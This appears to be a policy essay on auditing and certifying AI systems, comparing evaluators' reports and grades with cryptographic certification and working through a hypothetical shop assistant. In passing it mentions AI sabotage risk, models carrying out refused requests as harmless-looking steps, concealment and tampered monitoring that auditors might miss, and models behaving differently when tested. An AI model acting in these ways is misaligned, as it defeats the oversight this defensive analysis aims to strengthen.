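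Zorz also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Like "attack potential" in Common Criteria, these figures help a defender estimate how much effort an attacker would need. They are more useful than a pass or fail, but "every completed run" leaves out runs that stopped early, so readers also need to know how many did.

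### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which now also calls it CAISSI. The centre publishes assessments of named models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026.

NIST does not yet appear to have an AI counterpart to FIPS 140. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST draft whose comment period closed in March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on another draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Both drafts advise evaluators on how to run a test, whereas FIPS 140 sets requirements that a module can fail.

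Less is public about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November 2026 the administration declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Without those documents, a buyer has little basis for judging what testing under the framework shows about a model. A buyer of encryption can at least look up what the government tested, because NIST publishes the FIPS 140 standard and its list of validated modules.

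### Private evaluators

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reported its findings about the same OpenAI model as success rates. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's results on one set of hacking challenges appear next to those of its predecessor:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
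| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is clear, but the difficulty labels do not reliably predict scores. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on "Hard" challenges than on "Easy" ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on "Hard" than on "Medium". Either the sets are small or what is hard for people differs from what is hard for these models. A score of 39 per cent on "Hard" therefore does not mean that a model will score at least that on easier challenges.

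Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once". This is a suitable way to measure whether the model has an ability, but it can make the model sound more reliable than it is. A model that solves a challenge in one attempt out of five, on average, has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has done more than report scores. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR worked partly from non-public information and agreed with the overall conclusion, but criticised parts of the argument. It was assessing the developer's argument that the risk was low, much as a reviewer assesses a safety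 case. Validators of cryptographic modules do not give opinions of this kind.

The terms behind such work are often hidden. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each developer, and that some developers do not even disclose who tested their systems. A developer can also influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. If developers can block publication, published reports will tend to be more favourable than unpublished ones. AEF-1, a new standard for evaluators, partly addresses these problems by requiring disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to check statements against the standard, including whether they give the evaluator's identity, the scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication.

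### Grades and certificates

Several organisations offer buyers something shorter than a report, such as a grade. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark tests how a chatbot responds to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, and gives the chatbot one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent".

Most of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference built from existing models. A system graded "Good" gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, so if the reference fails on 2 per cent of prompts, a "Good" system fails on between 1 and 3 per cent. "Good" therefore means about as bad as the reference, which is not what most people would understand by the word. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, of 0.1 per cent unacceptable answers.

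Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a framework and a set of software tools that a company can use to test its own model for qualities such as fairness and robustness. The company also answers a checklist about its processes. If nobody else checks the results, the report is what ISO calls a declaration. AI Verify's documents include a warning that a system tested this way may still be biased or unsafe.

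For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an outside auditor examines a company's system for managing AI. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The company defines the scope, much as a developer does in a Common Criteria Security Target, and states which of the standard's controls apply. One company might include all its model development, and another only a customer-service chatbot. Both could advertise the same certification, so a buyer needs to read each scope before comparing them.

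The closest AI counterpart to a FIPS 140 certificate comes from TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe its audit catalogue, which has been in development since 2019. The catalogue covers secure software development, ethics and privacy, and the performance of the system itself. For performance, the audit has three ingredients:

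1. A statistical definition of the "application domain", meaning the situations in which the system will work.
2. A minimum level of performance, which is stricter where errors do more harm.
3. A statistical test on data sampled independently from that domain.

Suppose a recycling company wants a certificate that its AI system for recognising batteries on conveyor belts has an error rate below 2 per cent. The application domain is whatever passes the cameras at the company's three plants. An auditor draws 2,000 images at random from this domain and finds 24 errors, or 1.2 per cent. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1.7 per cent, so the system passes. With two errors in only 200 images, the observed rate would be 1 per cent, but the upper limit would be about 3.1 per cent, and the auditor could not certify the system.

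The result doesn't show how the system would perform at a fourth plant with different lighting. Schweighofer and colleagues found that poorly defined domains and data leakage are common mistakes in real audits. Data leakage occurs, for example, when photographs of the same battery end up in both the training and test data, so the system scores well by recognising that battery.

This method suits systems with one well-defined job. For a general-purpose chatbot, the domain would be anything people might type, including deliberate attacks, and nobody can draw an independent sample from it.

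### How these statements compare with an accountant's

| Statement | Subject | Nearest accountants' form | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Zero Energy | Three models in one test | Agreed-upon procedures | AISI designed the test itself and also draws conclusions about the pace of progress |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | One released model | Agreed-upon procedures | A government body does the work, with no need for the developer's consent |
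| Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | Two models compared | Agreed-upon procedures | Irregular also describes the newer model as stronger |
| METR on Anthropic's report | A developer's argument about risk | An assurance opinion | METR states no standard level of assurance |
| AILuminate grade | A chatbot's answers to test prompts | Agreed-upon procedures | A grade replaces the detailed findings |
| AI Verify report | A company's own model and processes | None, if the company tests itself | No independent party gives a conclusion |
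| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management system | Reasonable assurance | The conclusion does not concern any model |
| TÜV AUSTRIA certificate | A system in a defined domain | Reasonable assurance | The result has an explicit statistical limit |

The comparison is loose because few of these bodies work under accounting rules, but it shows that most evaluators report what they found and leave the reader to judge safety. METR comes closest to making that judgement, but it assessed only one kind of risk from one model.

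### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to state how far readers can rely on their audits. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | Sample conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents, for weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
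| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view inside key systems, safety documents and staff interviews, for months | About $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything, for several years | Several million dollars a year | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware |
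| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, continuously | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in established cryptography |

A higher AAL, like a higher EAL in Common Criteria, means more checking, not a safer product. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

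The AAL-1 sample conclusion is worded negatively, like a limited assurance report. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not count work this light as an audit, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The AAL-2 sample is more like a report on agreed-upon procedures. The auditor repeated some tests and checked whether the company had followed its own procedure, but gives no opinion on whether the procedure was any good. Only the AAL-3 and AAL-4 samples amount to positive conclusions about the whole company, and even these concern compliance with agreed limits, so none of the four is a statement that the company's AI is safe.

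Elsewhere, however, Brundage and colleagues give an example of an overall conclusion in which the auditor agrees with a company that the risk from its models "is currently low", which is an opinion about risk, like METR's. This opinion is the most important sentence in the auditor's report but the least well defined, because they do not explain how much evidence an auditor would need at each level before giving one.

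They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, and so would benefit from more auditing. Even so, their list of what each level misses is unusually frank.

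The cryptographic record suggests an addition to the list for AAL-4. At that level, auditors would rely partly on "hardware attestation", in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. The EUCLEAK attack recovered signing keys from certified chips. It required physical access, which an AI company has to all the chips in its own data centre. A company that extracted a signing key could forge the statements auditors rely on. Brundage and colleagues propose formally verified software and destructive tests of sample chips, but specialists repeatedly missed the flaw that EUCLEAK exploited.

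### Accurate findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about everything in a report and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating a part, or a simplified version, as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

- "Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines a company's best-known product but not its riskier systems. A public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal research model has few safeguards and more access to the company's computers.
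- "Configuration drift" occurs when the system changes around the model. The weights stay the same, but the company connects a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' questions to a different model.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out as a series of harmless-looking steps when other software gives it one step at a time.
- Security may be strong in one place and weak in another. If a thief can copy the weights from a badly protected research server, the safeguards on the public product no longer matter.

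Buyers have made the same kind of error with cryptographic certificates. Many of IBM's customers did not realise that the 4758's certificate excluded its banking software.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This would catch risks that a test of one model cannot, and the findings would be closer to what the public wants to know. But a broad audit is harder to specify, and its findings are harder to verify. A laboratory can list what a cryptographic module must do, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed enough criteria for auditing the developer of an advanced AI model.

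As a compromise, they would require auditors to describe the gap. An audit report would have to list the risks examined and explain any exclusions, including those caused by a company's refusal to give access. It would also state the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended repairs. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor attests is fair. This is stricter than the rules for the FIPS 140 mark.

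Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an "adverse inference" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite accounting standards as a precedent. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because an accountant who cannot get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, without assuming that the missing records would have looked bad. An AI auditor who did assume this would put more pressure on companies to give access, but would also be certifying a conclusion based partly on a guess.

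### When a finding should lapse

An accurate statement about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every finding list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. The auditor would also define in advance which changes are large enough to matter. If one occurred, the finding would automatically lose its status until someone reviewed it.

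They would have the parts that change faster checked more often. Auditors would look at a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and at training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as filters and the model's behaviour towards customers, and alert the auditor when these departed from the certified settings.

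Cryptographic certificates stop applying when a product changes, so NetScaler's users had to choose between a certified version and a repaired one. AI developers could face the same choice much more often. If a developer tightened a filter within hours of discovering a new attack, the safer system would no longer match the one the auditor examined, and a strict rule would penalise the developer for the repair. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but say there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

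Timing also limits what occasional audits can do. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so if a company made a material change to its system every six weeks, some findings would lapse before the auditor could publish them.

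## Should an AI certificate stop at conformance?

Larch 3 is a hypothetical AI assistant for an online shop that sells tools and cleaning products. It answers customers' questions and issues refunds. Its developer has written two requirements: Larch 3 must not issue a refund above $200 without staff approval, and it must not give advice that could injure someone who follows it.

The shop asks an independent laboratory to certify Larch 3. The laboratory could state only that Larch 3 met the written requirements. It could also judge whether Larch 3 is safe enough for this shop, or say how confident it is in each finding. Or it could check the requirements and then have skilled people try to break Larch 3.

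### The case for certifying conformance only

NIST validates cryptographic modules only for conformance, and there is a good argument for doing the same with AI. If a laboratory reports that Larch 3 refused all 500 test requests for refunds above $200, a second laboratory can repeat the test on the same version. If the results differ, the laboratories can find out why and, if necessary, withdraw the certificate. A general judgement that Larch 3 is safe is much harder to check, because two careful experts can weigh the same evidence differently.

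A laboratory that certifies only conformance also does not have to predict what customers will type or answer for risks it never examined. An official who works from a published list of requirements has less room to favour one company or punish another.

All of this depends on the requirements being good. Suppose a customer persuades Larch 3 to issue ten refunds of $150 on one order. Each refund is below the limit, so Larch 3 has met its requirement even though the shop has lost $1,500.

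Aviation has had the same problem on a larger scale. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical systems such as flight controls. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. The fault has always been in the requirements, usually because engineers missed or underestimated a hazard. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Nobody had properly dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing, and the plane crashed twice after its flight-control software responded to a faulty one.

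This evidence also supports conformance checks, which evidently work in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as slow, expensive and mostly elementary. Cryptographic laboratories have a worse record, since ScreenOS and OpenSSL's Dual EC code both failed existing requirements. AI certifiers would need good requirements as well as good checks, and they don't yet have those requirements for most AI systems.

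AI auditors cannot simply borrow criteria from older safety standards. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that under the standards for industrial machinery, engineers give each safety function an integrity level according to the risk, then choose from a list of measures for that level. An auditor can check every measure, but the standard does not include the reasons why those measures make the machine safe. Those reasons depend on its writers' assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple. That assumption holds for a light barrier that stops a machine but not for a robot that steers around people.

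AI classifiers are also far from meeting the reliability targets. At the strictest integrity level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of AI classifiers on common tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, so even the best erred ten times as often as that level allows. The comparison is rough, because the standards apply those targets to random hardware faults and set no such figure for software.

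A disclaimer protects the laboratory, but it does not solve the problem of weak requirements, and a customer who sees "certified AI" beside a chat window has no reason to look for the small print. Bloomfield and Rushby list poor communication with the public as one of three main ways AI assurance could go wrong, along with examining the wrong risks and using inadequate methods.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

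Bloomfield and Rushby favour assurance cases, of which safety cases are one type, and so do Adler and Klaes. The developer starts with a claim, such as "Larch 3 will not cause unacceptable harm to this shop or its customers", and breaks it into smaller claims about refunds, advice and the shop's ability to notice mistakes. The developer must give evidence for each smaller claim and write down the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim.

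Writing down assumptions can reveal conditions that a checklist would miss. In an example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera detects workers near a machine. The argument assumes that the camera can pick up a worker's body heat through any clothing, so the factory may have to restrict what workers wear.

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, in which the smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one. Anyone who doubts a step can record the doubt as a "defeater", and the developer must refute it or accept it as a remaining risk before finishing the case. For example, "A customer might ask for several refunds on one order" would be a defeater for Larch 3.

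Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measured claim from a useful one. "Larch 3 answered 3,000 questions without giving dangerous advice" is a measured claim. The shop wants to know whether Larch 3 will give dangerous advice next year, and it needs a theory to infer that from the test result. They say AI evaluation lacks such theories, so methods like random testing and red-teaming "deliver very low confidence".

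An honest safety case for a powerful AI model would therefore often fail today, by its advocates' own account. That is a serious practical objection if the law bars products from the market without one. It is also the strongest argument for asking for a safety case, because a laboratory could certify the same model's conformance without anyone noticing the missing theory.

Sometimes a developer can avoid the gap with a guard, a simple separate program that checks what the AI is about to do. For Larch 3, a guard could add up the refunds on each order and block any that took the total above $200. The laboratory could read the whole program, and the argument about refunds would no longer depend on how the model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this kind of argument to a statistical one. They point out that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain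 enough fissile material, which is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely.

Guards work best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard can easily add up refunds, but recognising every piece of dangerous advice about cleaning products is hard, and a guard capable of it would probably be another AI model with its own weaknesses.

A safety case also requires someone to decide how safe is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They cite a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers. A laboratory has no authority to set that threshold for the public. In Britain, the safety regulator published its approach to tolerable risk after a public inquiry into nuclear power.

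The judgement has to be about a system in a particular setting. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific aircraft. A laboratory could similarly judge Larch 3 in this shop, but not the general-purpose model inside Larch 3, which thousands of other companies might use for purposes its developer doesn't know about.

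The developer writes the case and wants it to succeed, which risks self-deception. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, and recommend "counter-cases", in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. A conformance check is less prone to this problem because a failed test is hard to explain away.

### How much difference confidence makes

An assurance case should lead to two judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident the assessor is in that conclusion. Certificates usually combine them, which can hide a very large risk.

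Suppose an assessor concludes that Larch 3 gives dangerous advice in one answer in a million, and is 95 per cent confident in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret this as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. If the argument is wrong, assume the true rate is one in 100. The shop should then expect a rate of

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the assessor's estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the assessor is mistaken. To keep that chance from adding more than another one in a million, the assessor would have to be wrong no more than once in 10,000 times. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby say critical systems need different methods and not just more effort with the usual ones.

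Brundage and colleagues propose reporting confidence through their four AI Assurance Levels. To make the levels meaningful, they suggest that auditors could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This power, like the power to revoke a Common Criteria laboratory's licence, would matter only if the body was willing to use it.

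A single confidence level for a whole audit can still mislead, because the laboratory could be almost certain about the refund guard and know very little about whether the system gives dangerous advice. Stating the confidence in each finding would be more useful. Grading confidence also does not settle what a certificate should cover, because a laboratory can be extremely confident about something trivial.

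### Searching for what the requirements missed

A laboratory could combine conformance checks with a search for vulnerabilities, as evaluators do under Common Criteria. It could give skilled testers ten days to try to make Larch 3 pay out too much or say something dangerous.

Some support for this comes from the nuclear industry. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "strategy triangle" of compliance with rules, evidence about behaviour, and analysis of vulnerabilities. They consider all three relevant for systems that could do great harm, and find evidence about behaviour the most compelling. They do not propose Common Criteria as the model for AI, so using it that way is an argument by analogy.

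The main benefit of a search is that it can improve the requirements. A tester trying to cheat the shop would probably need less than an hour to think of splitting a large refund. The developer could then rewrite the rule to limit the total for each order, and the laboratory could check the new rule on every later version. A laboratory that only ran the listed tests would keep passing versions under the old rule.

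The main weakness is that the result depends on who searches and for how long. Skilled evaluators missed the EUCLEAK flaw in chips, which accept a much narrower range of inputs than a chatbot does. A clean report from poor testers also looks the same as one from good testers.

A laboratory could measure its testers' skill by secretly planting ten weaknesses in a copy of the product and publishing how many they found. If they found only four, a clean report on the real product would mean little. The planted weaknesses might be easier to find than real ones, so even finding all ten would not prove that the real product had no weaknesses.

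The specification can also include the search. It could require that two specialists with full access to the software cannot obtain dangerous advice within ten working days. This limits the claim to a stated amount of effort, much as "attack potential" does in Common Criteria. Another laboratory could repeat the exercise, although it might get a different result.

### What a certificate does in law

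A laboratory may have little control over how a court or regulator uses its certificate, however carefully the certificate is worded. If the law treats conformance as proof of care, the disclaimer may make no difference to someone who has been hurt.

Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. The presumption extends only to requirements that those standards cover. Under Article 82, authorities can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The Act therefore distinguishes conformity from safety, as FIPS 140 does.

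An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in July. The delay gives standards bodies more time, which they need if the presumption is to have a sound basis. A lack of suitable standards can also keep good products off the market. Adler and Klaes warned in 2022 that autonomous machines might not reach the European market, even if they would make work safer, because the existing machinery standards did not provide for machine learning.

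California considered protecting developers more directly. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The person harmed could have challenged this presumption with evidence.

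Suppose a customer followed Larch 3's advice, mixed two cleaning products and inhaled toxic gas. If Larch 3 was certified at the time of the injury, the developer could have relied on the presumption. The customer would have had to show carelessness, probably without access to the developer's internal tests. A line in the certificate such as "this is not an endorsement" would not have changed that. A line such as "no assurance about advice on chemicals" might have helped the customer, because it would have shown that the developer knew of the gap.

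Supporters saw this as a fair exchange. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom, which backed the bill, describes companies volunteering for checks against a heightened standard of care in return for some protection from liability. Few companies may volunteer without a reward. But that protection would be most valuable to developers who expected to be sued, and the record of website trust seals suggests that weak checks could attract less trustworthy developers.

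The governor signed a very different version on 9 September 2026. The official summary of the enacted law does not mention a presumption of reasonable care. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", so no developer can have a certificate from one yet.

California also has not clearly decided what these organisations should certify. CIO Dive describes their job as assessing compliance with state law, but the official summary describes them as experts in assessing risk who identify their own measures and methods. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version provided for both. A commission would have written "minimum compliance standards" based on California law and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, so buyers could have seen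 which set of standards an auditor had applied.

Other states are at different stages:

- Illinois has gone furthest. Its AI Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the governor's office, makes it the first state to require regular independent safety audits of the systems it covers, MeriTalk SLG reports.
- Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to create a framework for verification organisations, as Tech Jack Solutions points out.
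- Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, the state would license such organisations. The Minnesota Legislature has a similar bill.

Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's rules if that standard has matching requirements for risk assessments and audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer then counts as compliant only as far as it meets the federal standard, and that failing to meet it violates the Illinois law. This serves the public better than a presumption of care, because a developer that claims the benefit of the standard also has to answer for departing from it.

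The US government's own testing may have the strongest legal effect without any public certificate. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, calls for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order describes this as voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licensing.

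It soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing.

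Conner writes for a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, and there are only two cases. The order itself still requires no licence. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose access to its market has good reason to treat a request as a requirement.

Outsiders cannot judge what a model has to do to pass the White House's tests. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

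A government has good reason to keep some hacking tests secret, but it could still publish the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. NIST already treats rules and tests separately for cryptography, publishing its requirements but using new test questions.

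### An example certificate

The table shows a certificate that a laboratory might issue for Larch 3. The certificate combines conformance checks with a search for vulnerabilities and gives the level of confidence in each finding. The right-hand column lists the earlier failure or weakness that each line is meant to keep from recurring.

| Line | What the laboratory writes | Problem it addresses |
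|---|---|---|
| Product | Larch 3, release 3.4: model weights (full hash attached), instructions version 12, order look-up tool 1.6 and refund guard 2.8. | Weights alone do not determine behaviour. IBM's customers did not realise that the 4758's certificate left out the banking software. |
| Setting | Written questions in English from customers of one named shop. | A test result from one setting may not hold in another. |
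| Specification | Published requirements, version 1.2. R1: refunds on one order total no more than $200 without staff approval. R2: no advice that could injure someone who follows it. | Outsiders can criticise a published specification, as cryptographers did with Dual EC. |
| Tests | We read the guard's code and tested R1 in the configuration that the shop uses. We put 3,000 questions to Larch 3, drawn at random from last year's messages, and a chemist checked the answers. | OpenSSL's Dual EC code worked only in test mode, and the generator named in ScreenOS's certificate never ran. |
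| Access and effort | Two specialists spent ten working days trying to break R1 and R2. They had the instructions, source code and model weights, but not the training data. They tried long conversations, misspellings and false claims of expertise. | A model may fail to show an ability because testers made too little effort to bring it out. |
| Findings | R1: met, according to our reading of the code and all tests. R2: no dangerous answers in 3,000, so we are 95 per cent confident that the rate for similar questions is below 0.1 per cent. The specialists found one dangerous answer, about a misspelled product name. The developer repaired the fault and we repeated every test on release 3.4. | A grade such as "Good" hides the numbers behind it. |
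| No assurance | We give no assurance about R2 in other languages or against deliberate attacks. We did not assess back doors, or whether Larch 3 behaves differently when it recognises a test. | Buyers need to know about specific gaps, as with NIST's caveat about the strength of keys. |
| Independence | The developer paid for this work. A public body chose our laboratory and reviewed our records. | Vendors may prefer lenient laboratories, and no government body reviewed the evaluation of the British PIN terminals. |
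| End of validity | 1 December 2027, or earlier if the product or setting changes or anyone demonstrates a breach of R1 or R2. The developer may install an urgent repair at once, and the certificate continues for 14 days while we test it. | NetScaler's users had to choose between a certified flaw and an uncertified repair. |
| Remaining risk | The shop's managing director has read the findings and accepted the remaining risk in writing. The shop will not use this certificate as evidence against an injured customer. | FIPS 140 leaves the risk to the operator without saying what it is. Banks cited certification against customers who disputed payments. |
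| Advertising | We do not certify that Larch 3 is safe. Anyone who advertises this certificate must print the "No assurance" line with it. | Clavister's announcement left readers to assume that the certificate covered its AI functions. |

The line about remaining risk leaves the managing director with a difficult decision. If Larch 3 answers two million questions a year, a rate just below 0.1 per cent would mean almost 2,000 dangerous answers. To lower that limit to 20, the laboratory would need 300,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them, and a chemist would have to check them all. The shop might sensibly decide to send every question about mixing products to its staff.

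Few customers will read a table like this. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a short "sentencing statement" that tells people who use a system why, and under what conditions, they can trust it. For Larch 3, the shop could put two sentences beside the chat window: "An independent laboratory tested this assistant on questions about our products. It can still make dangerous mistakes, so read the product label before you mix chemicals." The shop may not want to print the second sentence, which is a reason to make printing it a condition of using the certificate.

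The same form would not work as well for the general-purpose model inside Larch 3. A laboratory could identify the model and report its tests, but no one could describe the setting or accept the remaining risk for every future customer. Adler and Klaes offer a partial answer with linked assurance cases, in which the model's supplier guarantees certain properties under stated assumptions and each product's developer shows that those assumptions hold. If the supplier's guarantee were wrong, the written links would help trace the affected products, as certificates did for ROCA.

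Frequent updates are the hardest practical problem. If the developer of Larch 3 rewrote its instructions every week, the certificate would lapse every week. After each change, the laboratory could rerun the 3,000 questions, using software to flag suspicious answers for the chemist, but it could not repeat ten days of specialist work. The laboratory could keep the findings about R1 as long as the guard and its connection to the refund system did not change, and mark the specialists' findings about R2 as out of date until they had examined the new version.
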